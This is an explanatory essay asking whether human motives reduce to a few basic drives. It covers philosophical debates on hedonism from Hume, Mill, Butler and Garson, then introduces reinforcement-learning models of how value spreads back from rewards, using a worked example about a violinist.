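# Hierarchies of desires: can human motives be reduced to a few basic drives?

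## What it means to say that all desires come from a few

A hierarchy of desires is an ordering of the things a person wants, in which some wants depend on others. People want thousands of things, from a glass of water to the end of injustice, and many philosophers and psychologists have suspected that all these wants come from a few basic ones, or even from one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, Epicurus, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Sigmund Freud all argued for some version of the view that pleasure and pain motivate everything people do. Other psychologists preferred a list of instincts. These views differ in more than the number of basic desires, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

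A violinist might practise scales at nine because her father praises her for it. At forty she still practises every morning, though her father is long dead and nobody praises her for it. She would be puzzled if someone suggested that she was after anything but the music.

When asked why she practises, the nine-year-old says she wants to play her piece without mistakes. She wants that because her father will be pleased with her. If asked why she wants him to be pleased, she may say that it feels nice, or she may just stare. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a similar example in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to a book of 1751. A man exercises to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason why he hates pain. Hume concluded that reasons cannot go back for ever, so people must want something for its own sake.

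That is a good argument that every chain of "why" questions stops somewhere, but it does not show that they all stop at the same place. Hume went on to name virtue as another thing desirable on its own account, though he added, a little ambiguously, that this was for the "immediate satisfaction which it conveys".

### The vocabulary

Justin Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, defines the two ends of such a chain. A desire is instrumental if the person has it only because they believe that satisfying it will help satisfy some other desire. A desire that isn't instrumental is ultimate. The child's desire to practise was instrumental because she would have lost it if she had stopped believing that practice led to praise. The adult's desire to play seems to be ultimate, since it doesn't depend on any such belief.

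A father may want his daughter to thrive for her own sake and also because he sleeps badly when she is unhappy. His desire is still ultimate, because the belief about sleep is not his only reason for it. On Garson's definition, one thing promotes another by causing it or by being part of what it consists in. A desire to play this sonata well tonight can therefore be instrumental to a desire to make good music, even though playing it well is an instance of making good music rather than a step towards it. A person can have several ultimate desires, these can conflict, and a desire can change from one kind to the other.

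A derived desire is one that arose from a more basic desire, by reasoning or by learning. The violinist's love of playing is derived, because it grew out of a wish for praise, but it is now also ultimate. Much of the dispute about human motives is about whether a desire can be both derived and ultimate, and how it becomes so.

Basic drives, from which other desires derive, are inborn tendencies to seek or avoid a kind of outcome, such as food or bodily harm. A child's wish for her father's approval might express a basic drive towards attachment, or she might have learned to want approval because it came with food and comfort. A theory's primitives are the few basic drives or rewards from which its author tries to derive every other motive.

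The remaining terms come mostly from the study of learning. A primary reward is an outcome that the brain, or a learning program, treats as good without having learned to. Milk was one for the infant violinist. The word "bravo" was at first only a noise to her, but it came with a hug so often that she began to seek it for itself. It had become a learned reward, which psychologists call a conditioned reinforcer. A reward function is a rule that scores how good or bad each outcome is in itself. Suppose hers scores a hug at 10 and the click of an opening violin case at 0. A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow a situation. If opening the case has led to a hug four times in five, the click has a learned value of 8, although its reward is still 0.

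As an adult, the violinist may value playing only because it still leads to something else she finds rewarding, or playing may have become a reward in itself. One way to test this is devaluation, in which experimenters make a reward worthless and see which wants survive. With rats, they pair food with sickness. Suppose that at fifteen the violinist discovered that her father was tone-deaf and had praised everything. If she went on practising, her desire to play no longer depended on his praise. But it might have depended on applause instead, or she might have been practising out of habit, so survival alone does not prove that a desire is ultimate.

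These definitions don't require feeling, since even a very simple program can have a reward function. Valence is a separate term for the felt goodness or badness of an experience, such as the glow after the hug or the misery of a wrong note in public.

The definition of "desire" can carry assumptions about what motivates people. On the most widely held account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Some philosophers hold instead that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. This second account makes the link with pleasure part of what "desire" means, so anyone who adopts it cannot present that link as a discovery about people.

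### Four things called a hierarchy

People use the word "hierarchy" for at least four orderings of motives, and the violinist has a place in each.

The ordering of means and ends is the one that Hume's questions uncover. It depends on what she believes now, and a change of belief can rearrange it overnight. (Garson puts ultimate desires at the top of the ladder, while people who talk of digging for motives put them at the bottom. Nothing hangs on this.)

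The order in which a person learned her desires is a fact about her past. The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then become independent of them. One of his examples is a musician who first set out to master his instrument because a rebuke stung him. The musician is now beyond such taunts and loves the instrument more than anything in the world. "Whatever bond remains, is historical, not functional," Allport wrote, and he compared the earlier motive to a seed that no longer nourishes the grown tree. He was willing to trace every adult purpose back to infancy, but he denied that the infant's purpose still motivates the adult.

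Many bad arguments come from confusing how a desire began with what the person wants now. For example, even if a violinist came to music through praise as a child, it doesn't follow that praise is what she is really after when she plays today.

The psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs ranks needs by which ones people act on first when several are unmet. If the violinist has not eaten for two days, she will stop playing and look for food. It does not follow that her love of music came from hunger, or that she plays in order to eat.

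Levels of control describe how a brain or a program divides its work. When a string player decides to play a slow movement, that decision sets the aim for each phrase, the phrase sets the path of her bow arm, and circuits in her spinal cord adjust the muscles. A higher level sets the targets for the levels below it. Her highest-level purpose may well be the one she learned most recently, and the spinal circuits need not involve any desire.

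### Three claims about pleasure

Bentham opened his best-known book by saying that mankind is under "the governance of two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". He added that pain and pleasure determine both what people ought to do and what they will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes these claims as an ethical thesis and a psychological one. Garson saw that the psychological thesis is itself ambiguous.

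On one reading, the claim is about what people want. In this version, which Garson calls inferential hedonism, a person has any desire other than the desire for pleasure itself only because they believe that satisfying it will promote their own pleasure. ("Pleasure" is his shorthand for pleasure or the avoidance of pain.) They may believe that the thing they desire will cause pleasure, or that it is part of what pleasure consists in. Each person's only ultimate desires are then for their own pleasure and freedom from pain, and their other desires come from these by a kind of inference. If this is true, the adult violinist is no different in kind from the child. She plays Bach because she expects to enjoy it, and if she became convinced that she never would again, she would lose her desire to play.

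The other reading is about what makes a desire persist. According to reinforcement hedonism, people can have ultimate desires for anything, including the welfare of others, but each desire persists only because it is associated with pleasure. The person need not believe in the association or even notice it. The violinist may want the music to go well and give no thought to how she will feel. The reinforcement hedonist predicts only that her desire would soon disappear if it were no longer associated with pleasure. Garson loosely compares the process with natural selection. A person has a population of ultimate desires, some perhaps inborn and some acquired, and only those linked to pleasure survive. The claim does not cover instrumental desires, because the person's beliefs maintain them.

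Garson allows two ways for a desire to be "associated with" pleasure:

- Satisfying the desire regularly causes pleasure, or is part of what the pleasure consists in.
- The person gets pleasure merely from representing the desire as satisfied.

Garson's account has to explain why people hold on to desires that the world never satisfies. A monk can want sex all his life, and a pacifist can want world peace. On this account, each keeps the desire going by taking pleasure in the thought of its fulfilment, which Garson calls "a kind of 'virtual reinforcement scheme'". Someone may also enjoy imagining revenge while knowing that they wouldn't enjoy taking it. Inferential hedonists have trouble explaining this person's desire, but reinforcement hedonists don't.

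If imagined satisfaction counts, nearly every lasting desire will be associated with pleasure, because most people find it pleasant to imagine getting what they want. But that pleasure may result from the desire rather than sustain it. For reinforcement hedonism to be true, the pleasure must help cause the desire to persist, not just accompany it.

Reinforcement hedonism also doesn't explain where desires come from, since inborn and acquired desires must meet the same condition to survive. That all desires derive from a few primitive ones is a separate claim about origins. Allport accepted something like it but denied that the original motives still drive the adult.

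Ethical hedonism is the claim that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Money, by contrast, is good only for what it buys. An ethical hedonist would say that the violinist's playing is worth something only for the pleasure it gives her and her listeners, or the pain it spares them. That might be true even if she plays purely for the music's sake. It might also be true that everyone seeks only their own pleasure, even though other things are worth more. Ethical hedonism is a claim about value, so facts about what people want can't show whether it is true without a further premise.

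### What pleasure is

All three claims depend on what "pleasure" means, which is uncertain. On felt-quality accounts, an experience is pleasant because of how it feels. In the simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) traces to John Locke and others of his time, all pleasures share a single feeling. But it is hard to identify a feeling that a hot bath shares with an hour of playing difficult Bach with sore fingertips. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick looked for a constant quality in his own pleasures and could not find one. Defenders of the felt-quality view reply that the activities differ while the pleasantness is the same, or that pleasantness comes in a limited number of varieties.

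Other philosophers think pleasure is an attitude. For Fred Feldman, a sensation is a pleasure if the person who has it is pleased to be having it, and being pleased is a kind of favouring that cannot be analysed further. For Chris Heathwood, a sensation is a pleasure if the person, while having it, believes that she has it and desires to have it. On either view, taking a bath and playing Bach have in common something about the person's attitude towards them.

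The choice between these accounts makes a large difference to inferential hedonism. If all pleasures share a single feeling, inferential hedonism is the bold and risky thesis that everyone who has ever wanted anything has wanted it for the sake of that feeling. On Heathwood's account, a sensation is pleasant partly because the person desires it. Her pleasure in it then cannot explain that desire, and the hedonist who set out to reduce desire to pleasure risks reducing pleasure to desire instead. Feldman's account avoids this circularity, but he holds that attitudinal pleasures "need not have any feel", so a hedonism built on them may not be about feelings at all, and valence has no role in it.

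Reinforcement hedonists face a related danger. If "pleasure" just means whatever strengthens a desire, their claim is true by definition and therefore uninformative. Garson admits that he has no precise definition of pleasure and leaves the matter to neuroscience. That is acceptable as long as neuroscientists can identify pleasure by something other than its effect on desire.

Sidgwick's failure may be weaker evidence than it seems. Close attention to a task competes with feeling, and close attention to the feeling itself may do the same. A violinist who stops mid-phrase to inspect her enjoyment may find that it has gone. The encyclopedia suggests that pleasure may be "easier to notice sideways than straight on". If so, introspection is poor evidence for either account.

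### One primitive or several

A theorist who reduces all motives to the pursuit of pleasure and avoidance of pain works with one primitive, or one pair. Others begin with several separate drives, such as hunger, fear, attachment and curiosity. The first kind of theorist would say that the violinist learned as a child that scales lead to a pleasant feeling, while the second would point to attachment to a father and perhaps curiosity about the sounds the instrument could make, and would treat pleasure as a sign that things were going well.

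The views can also be combined. Hunger and curiosity may have different sources, and a person may still weigh them against each other on a single scale of how good or bad things feel. A theorist who reduces motivation to one thing should state whether that thing is the source or the scale.

A theory can seem to reduce all desires to a few drives by defining a drive so broadly that it covers anything. Allport complained that in the psychologist William McDougall's theory, the collector of bric-a-brac, the kindly old philanthropist and the mother of a brood all draw their energy from the parental instinct. A theory can also add a new drive for each awkward case, until the list of drives is as long as the list of wants. Allport took the disagreement among the lists of his day as a sign that none of them was right. That is weaker evidence than he thought, since one short list could be correct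 even if people disagree about what belongs on it. A reduction is worth having only if its primitive drives are few and fixed in advance, and if it explains how they lead to something like a love of Bach.

### What would count against each claim

Inferential hedonism would be false if even one person had one ultimate desire for something besides their own pleasure or freedom from pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, defenders of altruism say that some people have an ultimate desire for another person's well-being. It is hard to show that a desire is ultimate, however, because the hedonist can usually suggest a hidden expectation of pleasure behind it. Garson therefore asks for a case in which a person strongly wants something but expects no pleasure from it. Some Parkinson's patients come close, because they compulsively want more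 of the drug L-DOPA although they do not greatly enjoy it and may realise this. But Garson knew of no well-documented case that fully met the description.

Finding an altruist would not refute reinforcement hedonism. Better evidence against it would be a violinist who for years has got no pleasure or relief from playing or from the thought of playing, but whose ultimate desire to play is as strong as ever. Allport's explanation of lasting interests suggests that such a person could exist. He thought that these interests draw their force from discontent, because nobody ever finishes perfecting an art. A hedonist may answer that escaping discontent is a form of relief, so the case would need careful description. Garson noted that the theory could also be refuted if pleasure and the strengthening of desire were both effects of a common cause, with neither producing the other. Some researchers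 believe that the brain chemical dopamine is that common cause, but Garson did not think the evidence decisive.

A pair of cases equal in pleasure and pain but unequal in value would count against ethical hedonism. The philosopher W. D. Ross imagined two worlds with the same total pleasure and the same total pain. In one, the virtuous have the pleasure and the vicious have the pain, and in the other the reverse is true. Anyone who judges the first world better has a reason to reject ethical hedonism, whatever turns out to be true of human motives.

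The claim about origins is the hardest to test. A derived desire can outlive its source, so the claim is not refuted if the violinist still loves music after her father's death. To refute it, someone would have to find a desire that no plausible learning or reasoning could have produced from the primitives, and nobody can look for one until the theorist has said what the primitives are.

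## Philosophical arguments about what people ultimately want

Epicurus thought the basic human motives were pleasure and pain. In Cicero's *De Finibus*, a set of dialogues from the first century BC, an Epicurean defends this view by arguing that every animal seeks pleasure and avoids pain from birth, before anything could have corrupted its judgement. Epicurus thought this needed no further argument, just as people need none to know that fire is hot or honey is sweet.

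The Stoics, a rival school, drew a different conclusion from the same infants. Cicero's Stoic speaker claims that a newborn seeks what is good for it before it has felt any pleasure or pain, so its first attachment must be to its own preservation. Cicero agrees with the Stoics on this point, and adds that animals may be poor judges by nature, just as a stick can grow crooked without anyone bending it. A baby who turns to the breast for the first time has never tasted milk, which seems to favour the Stoics, but its hunger presumably hurts already, which favours Epicurus. Watching the baby can't settle the matter, because it would turn its head the same way whether it wanted milk, relief or survival.

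Even if Epicurus was right about babies, adults may have changed, since a desire can outgrow its origin, as Allport argued.

Bentham opens *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* by asserting, without argument, that pain and pleasure determine what people do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this claim is bolder than a hedonist needs. Weakness of will can stop a motive from producing an action, and people often misjudge what will please them. A man who steps into a shower expecting it to be warm and gets scalded was still seeking comfort. A sensible hedonist therefore limits the claim to people's motives and expectations.

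### Money, virtue and happiness

Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), had a harder job because he accepted that people want things other than pleasure, such as virtue, which some people want for its own sake. His explanation is still one of the clearest accounts of how a derived desire might become an ultimate one.

Mill thought that people at first want money only for what it will buy, but that it comes with so many satisfactions that they start to want it for itself. A miser's desire to have money may keep growing while his desires for the things it could buy fade. Mill thought that power and fame work in much the same way, except that they also seem to give a little immediate pleasure from the start. He treated virtue like money. People originally want it only because it leads to pleasure and, above all, protects them from pain, but later an honest woman may hate to lie even when nobody would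 find out. Mill thought this was fortunate, since the pleasures people acquire in this way last longer than the primitive ones and can even be more intense.

Mill concluded that the miser has come to want money as a part of his happiness. If so, people still want nothing but happiness, by which Mill meant pleasure and the absence of pain. He needed that premise for his proof that happiness is the only thing good in itself.

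G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), called Mill's claim that money can be part of happiness "contemptible nonsense". He argued that coins are not feelings, so they cannot be part of a feeling. Saying that they were, he wrote, would be like saying that a cab-horse is St Paul's Cathedral. He accused Mill of destroying the distinction between means and ends, on which hedonism depends.

Mill has an answer to the point about coins. He says that people who want virtue for its own sake want it because "the consciousness of it is a pleasure", or because the consciousness of lacking it is a pain. Similarly, the part of the miser's happiness would be his awareness of being rich, which, unlike the coins, is in his mind. But Mill then has to choose whether the miser ultimately wanted this awareness or the money itself. Suppose thieves have emptied the miser's vault and he will never find out.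 If he ultimately wanted only the pleasant awareness of being rich, he still has everything he wanted. That is inferential hedonism, and on this reading he never wanted money for itself. If he wanted the money itself, he has lost it, and inferential hedonism is false of him, though pleasure may still explain why he went on wanting it.

Mill's words support both readings, but the second fits better with his insistence that people can want virtue "disinterestedly, for itself". He also says that a person who got no pleasure from virtue, and no pain from lacking it, would not want it for its own sake, and a reinforcement hedonist would agree. So Mill is best read as keeping the claim that pleasure sustains people's desires but giving up the claim that they ultimately want only pleasure, although he denied giving it up.

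In one passage, Mill admits that people with fixed purposes carry them out without any thought of pleasure, and persist when the pleasure has dwindled or the pain outweighs it. He explains that desire first produces the will to do something, but habit can then take over, until "we often desire it only because we will it". If he is right, habit can sustain a desire without pleasure, which even a reinforcement hedonist has to deny.

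### Food and stones

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, had attacked hedonism more than a century before Mill. Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), distinguished self-love, which is a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular passions such as hunger, ambition, revenge and love of one's neighbour. He thought self-love was a real motive, but only one among many. His argument for this in the eleventh sermon is a single sentence. With some filling in from the philosopher John Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, it goes like this:

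1. People enjoy eating food and do not enjoy swallowing stones.
2. The difference is that they have an appetite for food and none for stones.
3. So, for some things at least, the pleasure of getting the thing comes from satisfying a desire for it, and would not come without that desire.
4. So people sometimes desire the things themselves, and not just the pleasure of getting them.

Tilley writes "some" because a cool breeze can please a person who had no prior desire for one. A "thing" here is anything except one's own pleasure, such as sleep or a friend's recovery.

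The philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1992 that the conclusion does not follow, because hedonists claim that the expectation of pleasure, not pleasure itself, comes before desire. Suppose a man has never tried oysters, and a friend tells him he would love them. He expects pleasure, so he comes to want oysters, and when he gets some he enjoys them because he wanted them. His pleasure depended on a desire, as Butler says, but that desire depended on his expecting pleasure, as the hedonist says.

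In the eighteenth century, the Scottish judge Lord Kames offered a version of the argument that might have closed this gap. Kames argued that a man would get no pleasure from doing a kind deed unless he already wanted to do it, so the desire must come before any expectation of pleasure. Tilley shows that this fails, because the man in the restaurant can expect to enjoy oysters before he wants any, either on his friend's word or because they resemble other things he has enjoyed. His expectation can also be well supported, for instance if he has liked every shellfish he has ever tried. The fact that he doesn't want oysters yet is no evidence against it, because expecting to like them will probably make him want them.

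Some scholars think Butler was arguing against a cruder opponent, who holds that every desire is directly for pleasure. On this view, which Tilley calls reductive hedonism, a woman who says she wants a new watch really wants the pleasure she connects with owning one. But a reductive hedonist would not accept Butler's premises as he meant them, and would take "an appetite for food" to mean an appetite for the pleasure of food. Butler's argument may stop a neutral listener from adopting reductive hedonism, but it begs the question against someone who already holds it.

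Tilley nevertheless found an important use for the argument. Many people believe in hedonism because they notice that getting what they want usually feels good, and they think the best explanation is that they wanted the good feeling all along and are skilled at predicting what will provide it. But if Butler is right about where some pleasures come from, satisfying a desire explains those pleasures, whatever gave rise to the desire. A mother who wants her son to recover will be delighted when he does, whether she wanted it for his sake or her own, so her delight isn't evidence for either motive. Tilley (2012), in *Hedonism*, had already given a simpler example of the same mistake. James doesn't visit home to be lectured, even though his mother lectures him about going to church and brushing his teeth every time he visits.

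Butler also answered a shorter argument, still popular, that a person always acts for himself because every desire he acts on is his own. Butler replied that, in this sense, even a man who ruins himself for revenge or for a friend acts from self-love, and we would need new words to distinguish him from someone who coolly calculates his own advantage. Tilley adds that satisfying a desire is not the same as satisfying the person who has it, since a man who wants to die by electrocution may get what he wants but won't enjoy it.

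### The paradox of hedonism

Butler argued that if happiness comes from satisfying particular desires, a person who desired only happiness would have no particular desires to satisfy. Mill thought he had experienced something like this during a depression in his twenties. "Ask yourself whether you are happy," he wrote in his autobiography, "and you cease to be so." According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Hedonism*, Sidgwick gave the paradox its name.

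Philosophers usually discuss the paradox as a problem for people who try to live by hedonism, but it also suggests an argument about motive. People whose only ultimate desire is for pleasure get very little of it, yet many people get a good deal, so these people must ultimately want other things as well.

This argument would be good if its first premise were secure. Dietz (2021) develops Butler's reason for accepting that premise in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, though his own target is a theory of well-being. If pleasure by its nature involves satisfying some independent desire, then someone who ultimately wants only pleasure cannot get any, even if she is perfectly rational, because she has no independent desire for things like pizza, films or hiking. But an inferential hedonist can reply that this person does want to go hiking, as a means to pleasure, and that satisfying this desire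 pleases her. Butler's defender must then show that only the satisfaction of ultimate desires can please, and it is hard to see why that would be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects to the theory of pleasure behind the argument, because pleasant surprises satisfy no earlier desire and people can take pleasure in pleasure itself, as when they are glad to feel relaxed.

The other reason for the premise is psychological. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which Jonathan Schooler and colleagues asked some people to try to raise their pleasure while listening to a melody that was neither clearly happy nor clearly sad, while others simply listened. Iris Mauss and colleagues did something similar with a happy film clip. In both cases, trying to feel better tended to backfire. People are also bad at forecasting which jobs, holidays and partners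 will please them.

These findings show that people who aim at pleasure often fail to get it, but not that they aim at anything else. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake, but he still wants to sleep, and he may learn to think about something else in order to do so. Similarly, a hedonist can throw herself into carpentry and forget about pleasure for an afternoon because she has learned that doing so brings her pleasure. Inferential hedonism is a claim about what a person's desires depend on, so it can be true of her even when she isn't thinking about pleasure.

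### Parents and natural selection

Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson took a different approach in *Unto Others* (1998), asking what sort of mind natural selection would probably have produced. They meant their argument to cover altruism towards other group members as well, but Garson concentrates on parents, where the argument is easiest to follow.

Parents generally care for their children, and natural selection explains why. It could have produced this care in two ways. An altruistic parent has an ultimate desire for her child to do well. A hedonistic parent ultimately wants only her own pleasure, but she enjoys looking after her child and believes that she will go on enjoying it. (A parent with both ultimate desires counts as an altruist.)

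Sober and Wilson compare these parents on availability, energy use and reliability. Availability means whether the necessary mutations were likely to arise among our ancestors. Sober and Wilson see no difference in availability, because both parents have the same basic capacity for beliefs and desires. Both should also use about the same amount of energy, since representing "you eat ice cream" takes no more calories than representing "I eat ice cream".

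Sober and Wilson argue that an altruistic parent is more reliable than a hedonistic one. The hedonistic parent will stop caring for her child if she stops believing that it will bring her pleasure or relief. That belief may be hard to keep when her baby has been screaming for hours and earplugs would bring relief sooner than calming the baby. The altruistic parent's care doesn't depend on this belief. Sober and Wilson therefore conclude that natural selection is more likely to have produced altruistic parents.

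The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that natural selection doesn't always produce the better design. Garson agrees, but says the argument was only ever meant as one line of evidence, alongside others from neuroscience and social psychology. On this point he cites Armin Schulz, who defended the argument against Stich in 2011.

Stich's more serious objection was that the hedonistic parent's belief need not be fragile. It might be what he calls a sub-doxastic state, so entrenched that no evidence can dislodge it. If a mother can't help believing that caring for her baby will bring her pleasure, she will get up at three in the morning as reliably as the altruist. Garson answers that such a belief would make the hedonist more reliable, but still less reliable than the altruist. Stich's parent needs a desire for pleasure, an unshakeable belief and a resulting desire for the child's welfare, while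 the altruist needs only the desire for the child's welfare. A mutation could prevent the belief from developing, and even tiny differences in reliability can matter over many generations.

Sober and Wilson's argument gives some reason to doubt that parents are hedonists, but it is weaker evidence than Garson takes it to be. The number of parts in a philosopher's description of a mind need not match the number of parts in a brain. The altruistic parent also needs some mechanism that picks out her own child and attaches the desire to it. The machinery of pleasure and pain was presumably in place long before, steering animals towards food and away from injury. Whether it was easier for evolution to extend that machinery or to add a new ultimate desire depends on facts about brains that Sober and Wilson's comparison does not establish.

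### Keeping pleasure but not as the goal

Garson uses the argument to reject inferential hedonism and keep reinforcement hedonism. Part of the appeal is that this reconciles Butler and Bentham. On this view, Butler was right that people want food, esteem and the good of others, not just the pleasure these bring, and Bentham was right that pleasure and pain govern every desire, even noble ones.

Garson also draws support from the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson's theory that pleasure and pain adjust how much animals value their goals. But he admits that an inferential hedonist could accept this theory too. The theory favours reinforcement hedonism only for someone who already has reason to reject inferential hedonism, so Garson's case depends heavily on Sober and Wilson's.

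Garson answers four objections. The most obvious is that the argument about parents also counts against his own view. If a mother's love depends on pleasure, it is fragile whether or not she has any beliefs about pleasure. Garson replies that Sober and Wilson could assume their two parents needed equal resources because the parents differed only in what they wanted. The rival to reinforcement hedonism is a different mechanism for sustaining desires, and nobody knows what resources it would need. This is a fair reply about resources, but it doesn't address the worry about reliability. A parent who spends a year getting far more misery than joy from looking after a sick child doesn't usually stop wanting the child to get well. Garson could say that the parent enjoys imagining the recovery. But frightened parents also imagine the worst, and someone would have to show that the pleasant thoughts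 are what sustain the desire.

Another, more minor objection is that a theory which allows real altruism should not be called hedonism. Garson says the name fits because, on his view, a desire to help others would vanish if it lost its link with pleasure.

Schulz raised the worry that reinforcement hedonism is true by definition. Garson replies that a desire could in principle grow stronger by some means other than pleasure. On one theory of addiction, for example, repeated use of a drug makes part of the brain's dopamine system so sensitive to the drug that addicts go on wanting it long after the pleasure has faded. Since this theory might be true, reinforcement hedonism might be false, so it is not true by definition.

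The objection Garson finds hardest is that something other than pleasure and displeasure might sustain ultimate desires. If a man enjoys helping homeless people, his desire to help will probably last, and if he always finds it miserable, he may lose it. But this doesn't show that nothing else could keep the desire going. Garson has no argument that nothing else does, and he leaves the question to science. This is a bigger gap than he suggests. Hardly anyone denies that pleasure strengthens some desires, so reinforcement hedonism is interesting because it claims that nothing else sustains ultimate ones. Mill's habits look like one exception, and the addict's sensitised brain may be another.

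Garson's own test for refuting the theory is to find a common cause of pleasure and of the strengthening of desire, which reflection alone could not do. Suppose that a burst of dopamine both strengthens a desire and, by a separate route, produces pleasure. Pleasure would then accompany the strengthening without contributing to it. To test this, an experimenter would have to remove the pleasure, leave the dopamine alone and see whether the desire still grew. A person who only examined her own feelings would notice the same thing whether or not the pleasure helped strengthen the desire.

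### Can anything refute hedonism?

Bentham wrote that every effort to throw off the rule of pleasure and pain "will serve but to demonstrate and confirm it". If disobedience would confirm the rule as well as obedience does, it is hard to say what would count against it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the debate over hedonism usually goes. When a critic mentions a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades, the hedonist replies that she expected a joyful afterlife, or at least half a second of heroic satisfaction. When the critic mentions a dying man who fights to stay alive although he knows he has much pain and little pleasure ahead, the hedonist replies that he must secretly expect some pleasure. If a wrestler has to choose between training that will hurt his knees and staying at home with a plate of linguine, the hedonist can explain either choice.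 The encyclopedia objects that this makes hedonism irrefutable, the same complaint that the philosopher Karl Popper made about psychoanalysis.

Being able to tell such stories is no evidence that they are true, because someone equally ingenious could trace every motive to survival or self-improvement instead.

Mill shows how easily a hedonist can slide from a factual claim into an irrefutable one. He calls it a "question of fact and experience" whether people want anything besides pleasure and freedom from pain, and he tells his readers to observe themselves and others. But he then says that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are "two different modes of naming the same psychological fact". If they are, observation cannot test his claim.

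Still, these complaints are about how people defend hedonism, not about hedonism itself. Each of the hedonist's explanations implies a prediction. If the soldier died for the sake of an afterlife, soldiers who don't believe in one should not make the same choice. If she died for a moment's satisfaction, she should have refused a death too sudden for her to feel any. A hedonist who names the expected pleasure in advance therefore risks being proved wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that hedonists who do this will meet a great many apparent counterexamples. Perhaps they will, but that would make their hedonism false rather than untestable, and critics should say which of the two they mean.

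### Questions for experiment

Argument alone can remove some bad reasons for believing in hedonism. A desire isn't selfish just because it is one's own, and the good feeling that comes with getting something doesn't show that the feeling was what one ultimately wanted. Sober and Wilson complained that many writers treat hedonism as the default and ask only defenders of altruism for proof. Without these bad reasons, there is little justification for doing so, though defenders of altruism have no proof either.

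The remaining questions are about what people and animals do when their motives favor different actions. The psychologist Daniel Batson gave people a chance to escape the sight of someone else's suffering, to see whether they would still help. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether anyone would plug into a machine that supplied any experience they liked, and researchers have since put versions of that question to ordinary people. Whether pleasure strengthens desires or only accompanies them is a question for neuroscience. Mill's story about the miser needs a step-by-step explanation of how something worth nothing in itself could become worth pursuing even after the things it once bought have lost their appeal.

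## Mathematical models of how long-term goals grow from primary rewards

Mill's miser at first wanted money for what it would buy, but came to want it for its own sake. Mill attributed this change to association, but he didn't say how much association it takes, how remote a desire can be from the original pleasure, or what happens when the pleasure stops. Psychologists and computer scientists have since written exact rules of learning that let them answer these questions, at least for a hypothetical learner.

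The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published one of the best known in 1972. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, gives it as:

V(next time) = V(now) + α × (R − V(now))

V is the learned value of a cue, and R is the reward that follows it. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the learner got and what she expected. Suppose the young violinist's father hugs her whenever she reaches the last note of her piece, a hug is worth 10, and her learning rate is 0.5. The last note's value starts at 0. It rises to 5 after one hug, 7.5 after two, and 8.75 after three, because each hug closes half of the remaining gap.

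This works for a cue that comes right before a reward. But no hug comes right after she tunes her violin, so R is 0 at that moment and the value stays at 0. People still want things that are many steps removed from any hug.

### How value moves backwards

Temporal-difference learning solves this problem by using later forecasts to correct earlier ones. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, Haas gives the example of a weather forecaster. On Monday she gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday she gives 60%. She can lower Monday's forecast on Tuesday, because she has better information by then, rather than wait until Saturday to find out how wrong it was.

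In the same way, a learner can correct the value of one cue by looking at the value of the next:

V(cue) becomes V(cue) + α × (r + γ × V(next cue) − V(cue))

Here r is any reward that arrives between the two cues. The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 0.9, a reward that arrives one step later counts for nine-tenths as much.

Now let the violinist's routine have three cues in a fixed order. The case clicks open, she plays a tuning note, and she reaches the last note of the piece. Then comes the hug, worth 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, and with each cue updated in turn as she meets it, the values go as follows:

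| | Case clicks open | Tuning note | Last note |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 trial | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After 2 trials | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After 3 trials | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Settled | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the first trial, only the last note gains value, because only it leads directly to a hug. On the second, the tuning note leads to the last note, which is now worth 5. That is 4.5 after discounting, and the tuning note's value rises halfway to it, to 2.25. On the third, the click leads to the tuning note, whose 2.25 is discounted to 2.025, so the click's value rises to about 1.01. The values stop changing when every cue correctly predicts the next. The last note is then worth 10, the tuning note 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the click 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. She will now cross the room to open the violin case, even though nobody has ever hugged her for opening it.

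Haas reports that neuroscientists found in the 1990s that the firing of dopamine neurons closely follows this rule. This is one reason to think brains do something similar.

A chain like this has two weaknesses, though, as an account of long-term goals. First, it needs repetition. The click gained nothing until the third trial. Some versions of the rule update several earlier steps at once, but even they require the learner to have reached the reward at least once, and people go to law school without ever having been lawyers. Second, discounting sharply reduces the value of distant rewards. At 0.9 per step, a cue twenty steps before the hug settles at only about 1.35. Even at 0.99 per day, a reward ten years away is worth less than a trillionth of its face value today. A hug at the end of ten years' training would not motivate anyone to practise unless there were rewards along the way or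 practising became a reward itself.

Planning reduces the need for repetition. Rigoli describes a planner as combining beliefs about what leads to what with a reward function. A planner who knows that the fridge contains chocolate, and that chocolate is worth 10, will open the fridge even though opening it is worth 0 in itself. A violinist who has heard that conservatoires lead to orchestras can plan to attend a conservatoire without having done so before. But everything in the plan except the final outcome is instrumental.

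### A forecast is not yet an end

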